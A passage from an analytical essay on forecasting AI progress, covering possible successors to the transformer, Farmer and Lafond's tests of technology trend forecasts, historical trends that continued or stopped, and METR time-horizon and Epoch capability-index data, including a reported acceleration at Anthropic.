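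This advantage may be shrinking. Moonshot reports that an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's work on optimising this kind of software late in the model's development. If AI can quickly write fast code for an unfamiliar design, labs can test more alternatives fairly. Chips will take longer to change, so a design that suits existing chips is much more likely to replace the transformer.

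The risk of a failed training run is harder to overcome. A frontier run is extremely expensive, and MiniMax found that a hybrid could look fine in small tests and disappoint at scale. One Manifold trader bet on transformers because he would be surprised if the labs put that much money into a new architecture. Hybrids avoid most of this risk because a developer can replace some layers, check the result and put them back if necessary. A completely different design can't be introduced gradually, so most rivals remain at small scale, and few people will pay for a larger test based on small-scale results.

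### What each outcome would mean for the pace

Progress can still be fast if the transformer survives in modified form. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the proprietary frontier when Moonshot released its weights. About three months later, Moonshot narrowed the gap to 64 days with K3.1 Pro, which uses the same base model and architecture. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the newer version differs mainly in its later training, which included substantially more reinforcement learning.

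A comparison of training compute could also understate how much the savings on long texts matter. If each token costs 27% as much, a developer can afford nearly four times as many for the same money. Reasoning models often do better with more time, so cheaper attention can improve their answers even when the underlying model has learned nothing new. This benefit depends on the length of the task and would be close to zero for a short question.

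A successor that was only more efficient would bring a smaller change than one might expect. Suppose it gave a constant 2.5-fold gain, the figure Moonshot reports for all of Kimi K3's improvements together. The training compute of the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so the gain would be a one-time jump worth about seven months of that growth, and the growth rate afterwards would be the same.

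A successor could change the slope if it improved faster with scale than the transformer, as transformers seem to have done compared with LSTMs. But the effect would be slow unless the difference was large. If the successor's scaling exponent were 10% higher, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply its advantage by only about 1.5, compared with an estimated 3.6 for transformers over LSTMs. The Olmo study's main test compares two models at a single size, so it can't show whether a gain is constant or grows with scale.

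A successor would be most likely to surprise forecasters if it could do something transformers can't. Pathway's goal, a model that learns from experience, is close to the continual learning that Khoja and Hiscott consider the main remaining obstacle to AGI. A model that kept learning in use could improve between training runs, and estimates of compute saved in training would miss that improvement. Pathway hasn't shown this ability in a leading model, and other labs may achieve it with transformers first. In that case, the pace of progress could change greatly even if the architecture stayed the same.

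## How well trends in other technologies have predicted what came next

Solar panels, transistors and many chemicals have decades of recorded prices, so researchers can make a forecast using only the data available in an early year and check it against what happened. Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They forecast every later year in each record from just five yearly changes in cost, then moved the starting point forward a year and repeated the process, producing 8,212 forecasts in all. The transformer's record is longer than five years, so the test is directly relevant to whether a short record can be used for forecasting.

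### A random walk with drift

The forecasting rule was that the average yearly change would continue. Farmer and Lafond worked with the logarithm of cost, which turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line. In their model, each year's log cost is the previous year's, plus a fixed average change (the drift), plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The effects of a shock persist. If a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price instead of returning to the old trend line. The effects of successive shocks therefore accumulate, and forecasts get less certain further ahead even when the forecaster knows the average rate of change exactly.

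Suppose a forecaster has seen m yearly changes and wants to predict t years ahead. With the error measured in standard deviations of the yearly changes, the expected squared error is

((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (t + t²/m)

The first t represents future shocks, which accumulate over time. The t²/m comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast and shrinks with more data. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster having to estimate the size of the shocks from the same few years.

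With nine yearly changes and a forecast five years ahead, the formula gives 8/6 × (5 + 25/9), or 10.4. The typical error is the square root of this, about 3.2 times the standard deviation of the yearly changes. Thirty years of data would reduce it to 2.5. At ten years ahead, the typical error is 5.3 with nine years of data and 3.8 with thirty. Even with unlimited data, it would be 3.2, because nobody can predict the shocks. The formula needs more than three yearly changes to give a finite answer, so it gives none for reasoning models, which have existed for only two full years.

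How much these errors matter depends on how fast the technology improves. The table applies the formula to four technologies, using the drift and volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured over each technology's full record.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Forecast fall over ten years | Typical error with 9 years of data | Typical error with 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 10% | 2.7-fold | factor of 2.2 | factor of 1.8 |
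| Transistors | 39% | 150-fold | factor of 3.6 | factor of 2.5 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 90-fold | factor of 7.5 | factor of 4.2 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 4,400-fold | factor of 80 | factor of 23 |

Someone with nine years of data on transistor prices would have forecast a fall of between 40-fold and 530-fold over the next decade. That range is wide, but it still rules out many outcomes, including an end to the fall in prices. For solar modules the range is 1.2-fold to 6-fold, which barely rules out prices staying flat.

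DNA sequencing improved fastest and was also the most erratic. Across the whole sample, Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies fluctuated more, with a yearly standard deviation of roughly three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. They had no reason to expect this pattern, and suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. For a fast-improving technology that fits the pattern, a five-year forecast based on nine years of data is typically off by about half the expected progress, measured in logarithms. If the forecast is a hundredfold gain, anything from tenfold to a thousandfold would be unsurprising. AI is improving quickly, so a forecaster should expect a range closer to this one than to the narrow range for a slowly improving chemical.

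Observed squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, which makes the typical error about 1.4 times as large and widens the transistor range to between 25-fold and 900-fold. The errors were probably larger because unusually good or bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for these runs, the predicted errors matched the real ones fairly well up to 20 years ahead.

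Older data also improved the forecasts for these technologies. The errors kept falling as the researchers increased the number of yearly changes from 4 to 16, by about as much as they should if the drift stays the same. This favours including the years before 2024 when forecasting AI, unless reasoning models changed the underlying process.

### What the sample leaves out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, American corn and nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. They judged each technology on its full record, including the years the forecasts were supposed to predict, so one that improved for a while and then got worse could easily have been excluded. The test therefore measures how well we can forecast technologies that turned out to improve, and nobody forecasting in 2026 knows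 for certain that AI will be one of them.

The excluded group may also be the more typical one. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. AI differs from those technologies because it has already improved a lot. But nuclear power's output had also grown a lot by 1980, and extending that trend would have given a far too optimistic forecast.

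Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 are chemicals, and many of their records stop around 1972 because they come from a consultants' book published that year. Only five technologies fell in cost by more than 20% a year: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. These are the closest comparisons for AI, but five is a small sample.

Nearly all of the records are of costs or prices, while most people want to forecast what AI can do. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) offers some evidence that the pattern extends beyond cost, citing a series of studies in which the performance of individual technologies also improved exponentially over the long run. But most of those performance measures have natural units, such as bits stored or watts produced. Benchmark scores don't, so "twice as capable" may mean nothing. The nearest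 AI equivalent to a cost is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and we can't infer from a steady fall in that compute how quickly models will gain new abilities.

### Later tests

Some researchers prefer to predict cost from production instead of time. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six rules for predicting cost on 62 technologies. Wright's law predicted costs most accurately, and a simple exponential trend in time was nearly as accurate.

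Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the 2015 test with production data for 51 technologies. They based the Wright's law forecasts on actual future production, which no real forecaster would know, yet these forecasts were only slightly more accurate than those from the time trend. This is because cumulative production tends to grow at a steady exponential rate, so predicting from production is much the same as predicting from time.

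Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts when production growth changes. In the 2017 study's data, cumulative production of solar modules doubled about every 2.2 years, and each doubling cut the price by about 23%. If doubling took twice as long, Wright's law would predict that the price would fall by 6% a year instead of 11%, while the time trend would still predict 11%. AI forecasters face the same choice between rules if growth in training compute slows. The 2017 results don't show which rule would predict better, because production of most technologies in the sample grew too smoothly to separate the two.

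Way and colleagues then applied the production-based method to solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Most later solar, wind and battery costs fell within the 95% forecast ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, but their ranges were wide enough to reflect this.

Trend forecasts have also been more accurate than experts' forecasts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts starting from various past years with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The trend methods' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central estimates were closer. Nearly all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress. One of the researchers cautions in CMCC's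 *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the test covered one period and a group of related technologies. If the same climate policies made several of them cheaper at once, the six successes are weaker evidence for trend forecasting than six independent ones would be.

No single method is best for every technology, though. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a test on two kinds of welding in which an S-shaped curve predicted one best and a statistical time-series method predicted the other best. If the best method can differ between such closely related technologies, a method's success with solar panels is only modest evidence that it will suit AI.

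The newest test covers trends that level off. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, collected the adoption curves of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that they had very similar shapes. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual adoption were typically correct to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. This was possible even though an early sigmoid looks like an exponential, because the forecasters knew from other technologies roughly what shape to expect.

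The same method may not work for AI capability. All 120 technologies in the study succeeded, and adoption has a fairly natural ceiling, such as the number of people who could buy a phone. We don't know the ceiling for capability, or whether progress towards it follows a standard curve. Even for solar power, the study's 90% range for yearly output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a factor of 16.

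### Forecasts of a levelling-off that didn't come

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a yearly outlook that many planners rely on. Its outlooks from 2002 to 2010 showed the world adding between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015. The world actually added 50, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the agency's main scenario in 2018 still showed yearly installations declining steadily until 2035. The world added 664 gigawatts in 2025, about thirteen times as much as in 2015.

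*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, describes how the International Energy Agency (IEA) repeated its error. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then drew a roughly flat line from there. The IEA replies that these scenarios show where existing policies lead and aren't forecasts. That is a fair defence of any single outlook, but it doesn't help a planner who needed to know how much solar power to expect.

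Forecasts of cost were wrong in the same direction. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the real fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied that solar systems would get 23% cheaper, but they got 80% cheaper. Many such models also assumed a minimum cost, and real costs have repeatedly fallen below those minimums.

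Standard ways of fitting an S-curve may add to the problem. *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis, finds that they tend to put the ceiling too low. A forecaster who uses the usual software can therefore predict an early levelling-off without being pessimistic.

Extending the trend hasn't always worked for solar power either. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that solar output had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades and at that rate would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar still supplies well under 10%. They had presented the 20% figure only as an extrapolation, and had correctly warned that production follows an exponential trend less closely than cost does.

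Growth in solar installations may have stopped for now. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reported an industry estimate of 612 gigawatts for 2026, the first fall in more than twenty years. The industry body SolarPower Europe attributes the fall to a 24% drop in China after policy changes there and expects growth everywhere else. The research firm BloombergNEF expects much slower growth even after installations recover, according to pv magazine's *Global solar demand on track for first annual decline in two decades* (2026). It had predicted the fall in late 2025. Analysts who followed the market closely thus predicted a fall that no curve fitted to past installations would have shown.

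Birth rates are a similar case, although they aren't a technology. In countries where births were falling, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would soon slow, but it continued at about the same pace. Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that South Korea's rate may have flattened in 2025, while Chile's and Colombia's are still falling.

Alexander picked these examples because the forecasters were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often predictions of a levelling-off fail. We would also need the predictions that came true, and people rarely collect those.

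### Trends that did stop

Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes each second, rose quickly for decades and then slowed sharply. Intel's 8086 chip ran at 5 million steps a second in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in 2004, an increase of about 29% a year. At that rate, chips in 2024 would have run at over 600 billion steps a second. The fastest desktop processors that year reached about 6 billion, so extending the earlier trend would have produced a forecast about 100 times too high.

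A long record didn't protect against this. Farmer and Lafond found a pattern linking a technology's volatility to its rate of growth. If clock speed had fit that pattern, a forecast from 26 years of data would typically have been off by a factor of about 4 after twenty years, or 6 or 7 after correcting for the formula's overconfidence. The actual miss was a hundredfold, far larger than either figure. Their tests do include some broken trends, which they found were too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts overall. But that result is an average over many technologies, so it is little help to someone forecasting a technology whose trend breaks.

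Engineers could see why chip speeds stopped rising. For decades, smaller transistors had also needed less voltage, so chips could run faster without getting hotter. In the early 2000s, the voltage could hardly fall any further without current leaking through the transistors, and higher speeds began to produce too much heat. Someone watching power consumption had a warning that they couldn't have gotten from past speeds alone.

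Transistors kept shrinking, however, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. Computers kept getting more powerful at work that they could divide into parts, while programs that had to run one step at a time gained much less. This is partly why transformers replaced LSTMs. A 2004 forecast of clock speed was badly wrong, but a forecast of total computing power from the same year could have been about right.

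Computing power per dollar kept rising through larger changes than this one, as the basic component went from electromechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors, then to integrated circuits. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found faster-than-exponential progress over these long periods. They suggest that a constant rate of improvement may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less. So a trend can last much longer than any of the technologies behind it, and the end of one component's progress is weak evidence that the whole trend will end.

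But each replacement needs someone willing to pay for it, and the airspeed record stopped rising because no one would buy a faster plane. An American SR-71 spy plane set the record for a crewed jet in July 1976, and it still stands fifty years later. The rocket-powered X-15 had flown twice as fast in 1967, so physics wasn't the obstacle. Satellites could photograph other countries without risking a pilot. Concorde was much slower than the SR-71, but airlines found few passengers who would pay even for that speed, and they retired it in 2003.

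Lindy's law would not have helped someone forecasting aircraft speeds in 1976, the year they stopped rising. Counting from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, the trend was 73 years old, so under the rule it had even odds of lasting until 2049. This test is unfair because it uses the year the trend stopped, and the rule is bound to fail on some dates. Still, a forecaster who asked who would buy a faster plane could have done much better than one who looked only at the trend's age.

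Chipmaking has come closer to stalling than its steady progress suggests. In 2018 GlobalFoundries, then one of the few companies still developing the most advanced chips, gave up on the next generation because it couldn't justify the expense. Progress continued because TSMC, Samsung and Intel kept investing. The trend would have stopped only if all three had given up too, and the record of past improvement shows almost nothing about how close any of them was to doing so.

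## What the record of AI capability shows, and what it is too short to show

Benchmark scores have no natural unit, so METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them, which is usually several times less than a person would take.

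### How METR computes a horizon

METR began with 170 tasks and has used 228 since January 2026, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longest take a person about 30 hours. A program scores each answer as a success or a failure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without a usable human time, it relies on an expert's estimate.

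A model then tries each task about six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's horizon, the task length t at which its probability of success p is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less.

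The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is mostly an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

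### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The table combines estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, with METR data republished by Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on the revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
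| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | | at least 16 hours |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every 196 days. On the revised tasks it has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

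Part of the difference comes from the change of tasks. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line between them steeper. But growth also sped up on the original tasks, where the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

Claude Mythos Preview looks like a sudden jump compared with the seven-month trend, but not compared with the recent one. Anthropic released it about four and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 5.3 hours. Over that period, doubling every 196 days would give 8.6 hours, doubling every 131 days would give 11 hours, and doubling every 89 days would give 15.5 hours. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, which fits the fastest rate best, but the 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours includes all three predictions.

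### A sigmoid fitted in February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani, the Wharton team whose forecast Alexander criticises, made the best-known case that this growth is about to slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, before the paper was published. METR had also fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future.

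Ge and colleagues' result depends on how they scored the fit as well as on their newer data. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so the latest models almost entirely determine the fit. By their measure, giving GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes instead of two seconds is a smaller mistake than missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes by 4%. The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't fair, since the two curves were built to minimise different errors, and they present their result as a plausible alternative rather than a refutation.

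The paper doesn't give a ceiling, but a sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes in June 2025, so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the paper's data, and METR put its horizon at 289 minutes on the original tasks. That alone was weak evidence against this ceiling, because the interval for Opus 4.5 went down to about 110 minutes. Mythos Preview clearly exceeded the ceiling. Even the bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, is two and a half times the estimated ceiling, a far larger gap than the change of tasks could explain.

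METR's more general objection to sigmoids is that, early in the curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Suppose a horizon starts at about one hour and doubles every four months. The table compares an exponential with two sigmoids that have the same early growth, with ceilings of 64 and 640 hours.

| Month | Exponential | Ceiling of 64 hours | Ceiling of 640 hours |
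|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3.8 hours | 4 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 12.8 hours | 15.6 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 58 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 51 hours | 183 hours |

A measurement of 12.8 hours at month 16 would imply a ceiling of 64 hours, while one of 15.6 hours would imply a ceiling of 640 hours. METR's interval for Mythos Preview, which is near this level, is far too wide to distinguish between the two. By month 32, the exponential is five times as high as the sigmoid with the 64-hour ceiling.

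METR adds that it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. But under the lower ceiling, the horizon still grows 3.4-fold between months 8 and 16 instead of fourfold, and nobody could notice that difference in real data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites an analysis by Jonas Moss. According to the title of that analysis, METR's data "can't distinguish between trajectories". The performance of 2026 models has ruled out one particular ceiling, but a sigmoid with a ceiling of a few hundred hours would still fit.

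### Whether growth needs new breakthroughs

Ge and colleagues also proposed a two-part model, which does not depend on the June 2025 inflection. It multiplies an AI model's base ability by a factor for its reasoning, and each part follows its own sigmoid. Base ability comes from pretraining and other training that doesn't teach reasoning. If both parts double every year, their product grows fourfold a year. If base ability then levels off, the product only doubles each year, and if reasoning levels off too, the product stops growing. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of technologies, in which growth looks exponential at first, slows as each technology matures, and stops once the last one has matured.

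When fitted to METR's data, the model puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. The forecast was therefore also too low for Mythos Preview. With a doubling time of seven months, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes would have grown to about four and a half hours by April 2026, little more than half the lower end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview.

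There is also some reason to doubt that base ability levelled off in 2024. On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 128 in May 2024. In July 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 140, about the level of the first full reasoning models. Developers may have used reasoning models to help train such systems, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate base ability.

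The sceptics' point that a straight trend may depend on new methods arriving in time still stands despite these failures. Extending METR's line assumes either that reasoning can still improve a lot or that something else will take over from it. The horizon data don't show which assumption is right, and Ge and colleagues leave the question to people who know the field.

### The acceleration of 2024

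The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more subjects than METR's tasks. It jointly estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models, so two models that were never run on the same benchmark can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. Epoch fixes the index's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In data from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. The 90% interval for this speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up less, by 40%, in October 2024.

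Someone who extended the earlier trend in April 2024 would have expected a best score of about 141 nineteen months later, in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month, and OpenAI's o1 had already passed 141 in December 2024, almost a year ahead of the forecast. The forecast would have underestimated progress, whereas sceptics of short records usually warn about overestimates.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the change using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This is a better test than Ge and colleagues' because it scores each curve only on data that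 was not used to fit it.

On three of the four measures, progress had accelerated. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit nearly as well on each measure, including some that keep getting steeper, so the test shows that progress sped up but not whether it is still speeding up.

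WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, unlike the conditions labs have been training for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Still, the three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer. Progress may not have sped up as much in subjects where answers are harder to check.

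None of the eight curves in the test levels off. The slowest is a straight line, and most of the others can only bend upwards. The test can therefore show whether progress has sped up since 2023, but it provides no evidence in the dispute over whether progress follows a sigmoid.

The evidence that reasoning models caused the change is also weaker than it looks. The ECI's break came in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and even the 90% interval for its date ends in August. The method may explain the early date. Epoch's earlier analysis required the two trend lines to meet, which would place the break too early if reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope. The later analysis allowed a jump and found one. Labs also began spending more computation on each answer at about the same time, and the data can't separate the effect of this from that of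 the new training.

The clearest change of pace in the record came from training and running transformers differently, though the exact mix of causes is uncertain. A new architecture was not among them, since reasoning models are still transformers. Knowing the transformer's age or how often architectures are replaced would not have helped anyone predict the change. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is much less visible in the sparse early data that Ho and colleagues collected.

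### What a doubling means

On METR's chart, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, checked whether the two steps are equally hard by reanalysing the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take.

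Tasks of most lengths get steadily harder for models as they get longer, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder than shorter ones. A model that becomes slightly more capable can therefore pass through this range quickly, and Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the step from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024, when progress seemed to speed up.

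Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's data, and another of their results suggests that the acceleration is real. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line, so it effectively averages over the flat stretch. METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are wrong.

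The human times are another source of error. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in November 2026 with the uncertainty in those times included, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.

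The slope would change if the errors grew with task length. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. METR's own checks have found smaller effects from the choice of statistical model. In a March research note, METR (2026) reports that capping task lengths at eight hours lowers the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

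So the growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon, at least within the range that the tasks cover. There are no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should keep the same relation between human time and difficulty. The curve could have another flat stretch there, or a steep one. If it were flat at around a week, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little change in the models.

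### Tests that wear out

A benchmark stops being useful when the best models pass nearly all of it. Suppose one model answers half the questions on a test correctly and a better model answers 73%. On an easier test where the weaker model gets 97%, the same difference in ability gives the better model about 99%, so the gap is 2 points instead of 23. A chart of raw scores therefore flattens as it approaches 100% even when ability rises at a steady rate, and readers can easily mistake the flattening for a slowdown in AI.

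METR's horizon has no maximum score, but the fitted curve needs failures as well as successes to show where success drops to one half. The strongest models now fail few of the tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on the longest ones. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only 5 of them. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The interval around the estimate for Mythos Preview covers almost a year of progress at the rate since 2023, so the estimate is nearly useless for detecting a change of pace over a few months.

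Replacing outdated tests shortens the record at its early end. When METR revised its tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the older models were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools. METR can extend its trend back to 2019 only by combining old estimates with new ones. Epoch's analysis of the ECI starts in December 2021 because too few earlier models had been tested on enough of the same benchmarks. Only 17 models in the analysis set a new high score.

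The transformer is nine and a half years old, but the record on any one measure is much shorter. Consistent test data from the period of reasoning models covers about two years. Adding more benchmarks only partly solves this, because most test the same models on similar work, so a rise in scores on three benchmarks when o1 appeared is closer to one observation than to three.

The ECI was designed to keep tracking progress after individual tests stop being useful. However, the ranking of AI models does not determine how far apart their scores should be, and stretching the upper part of the scale would turn a steady trend into an accelerating one. The ECI sets these distances using a reasonable statistical model of how ability affects test scores. The claim that progress nearly doubled in 2024 depends on that statistical model, unlike the claim that o1 outperformed GPT-4o.

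### The pace since October 2025

METR moved to longer and less tidy tasks in the autumn. The new results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review* (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

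METR's review of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model from November, illustrates the shortage of good tests. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on one task, training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. This is evidence against the levelling-off that Ge and colleagues' two-part model predicted for the summer of 2026, but it doesn't provide a measurement to add to a trend line.

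The strongest evidence of a recent change of pace comes from inside one company, Anthropic. It keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, which also includes unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's progress with access to internal information. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the main estimate, a 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3-fold to 3-fold for the broader speed-up in capabilities.

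The comparison period is less clear. Mowshowitz describes it as March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says it is the previous twelve months. Either period falls almost entirely after the acceleration of April 2024, so this would be a second acceleration.

Epoch's data make a 1.9-fold increase in the rate plausible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about METR's chart, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, almost the same as the 15.5 that Epoch measured across all companies after April 2024. The two indexes may use different scales, but the agreement is reassuring. If the new rate lasted a year, Anthropic would gain about 14 points more than at the old rate, which is the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

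dprkay suspects that the chart combines a jump with a more modest change of slope. The jump came with Anthropic's first Mythos model, and afterwards the slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone, but this combination also fits the points well. The distinction matters a lot to a forecaster, because a jump that has already happened adds nothing to next year's growth. Over the next year, METR's trend implies a gain of 29 points, dprkay's version about 25, and a jump alone only 15.

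Outsiders can't do much to settle this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for much of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence. The public has only one year of scores from a single company, on an index the company maintains. Those scores cast doubt on a constant pace at Anthropic since 2024, but they don't establish a new rate for the whole industry.

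### Benchmarks and ordinary work

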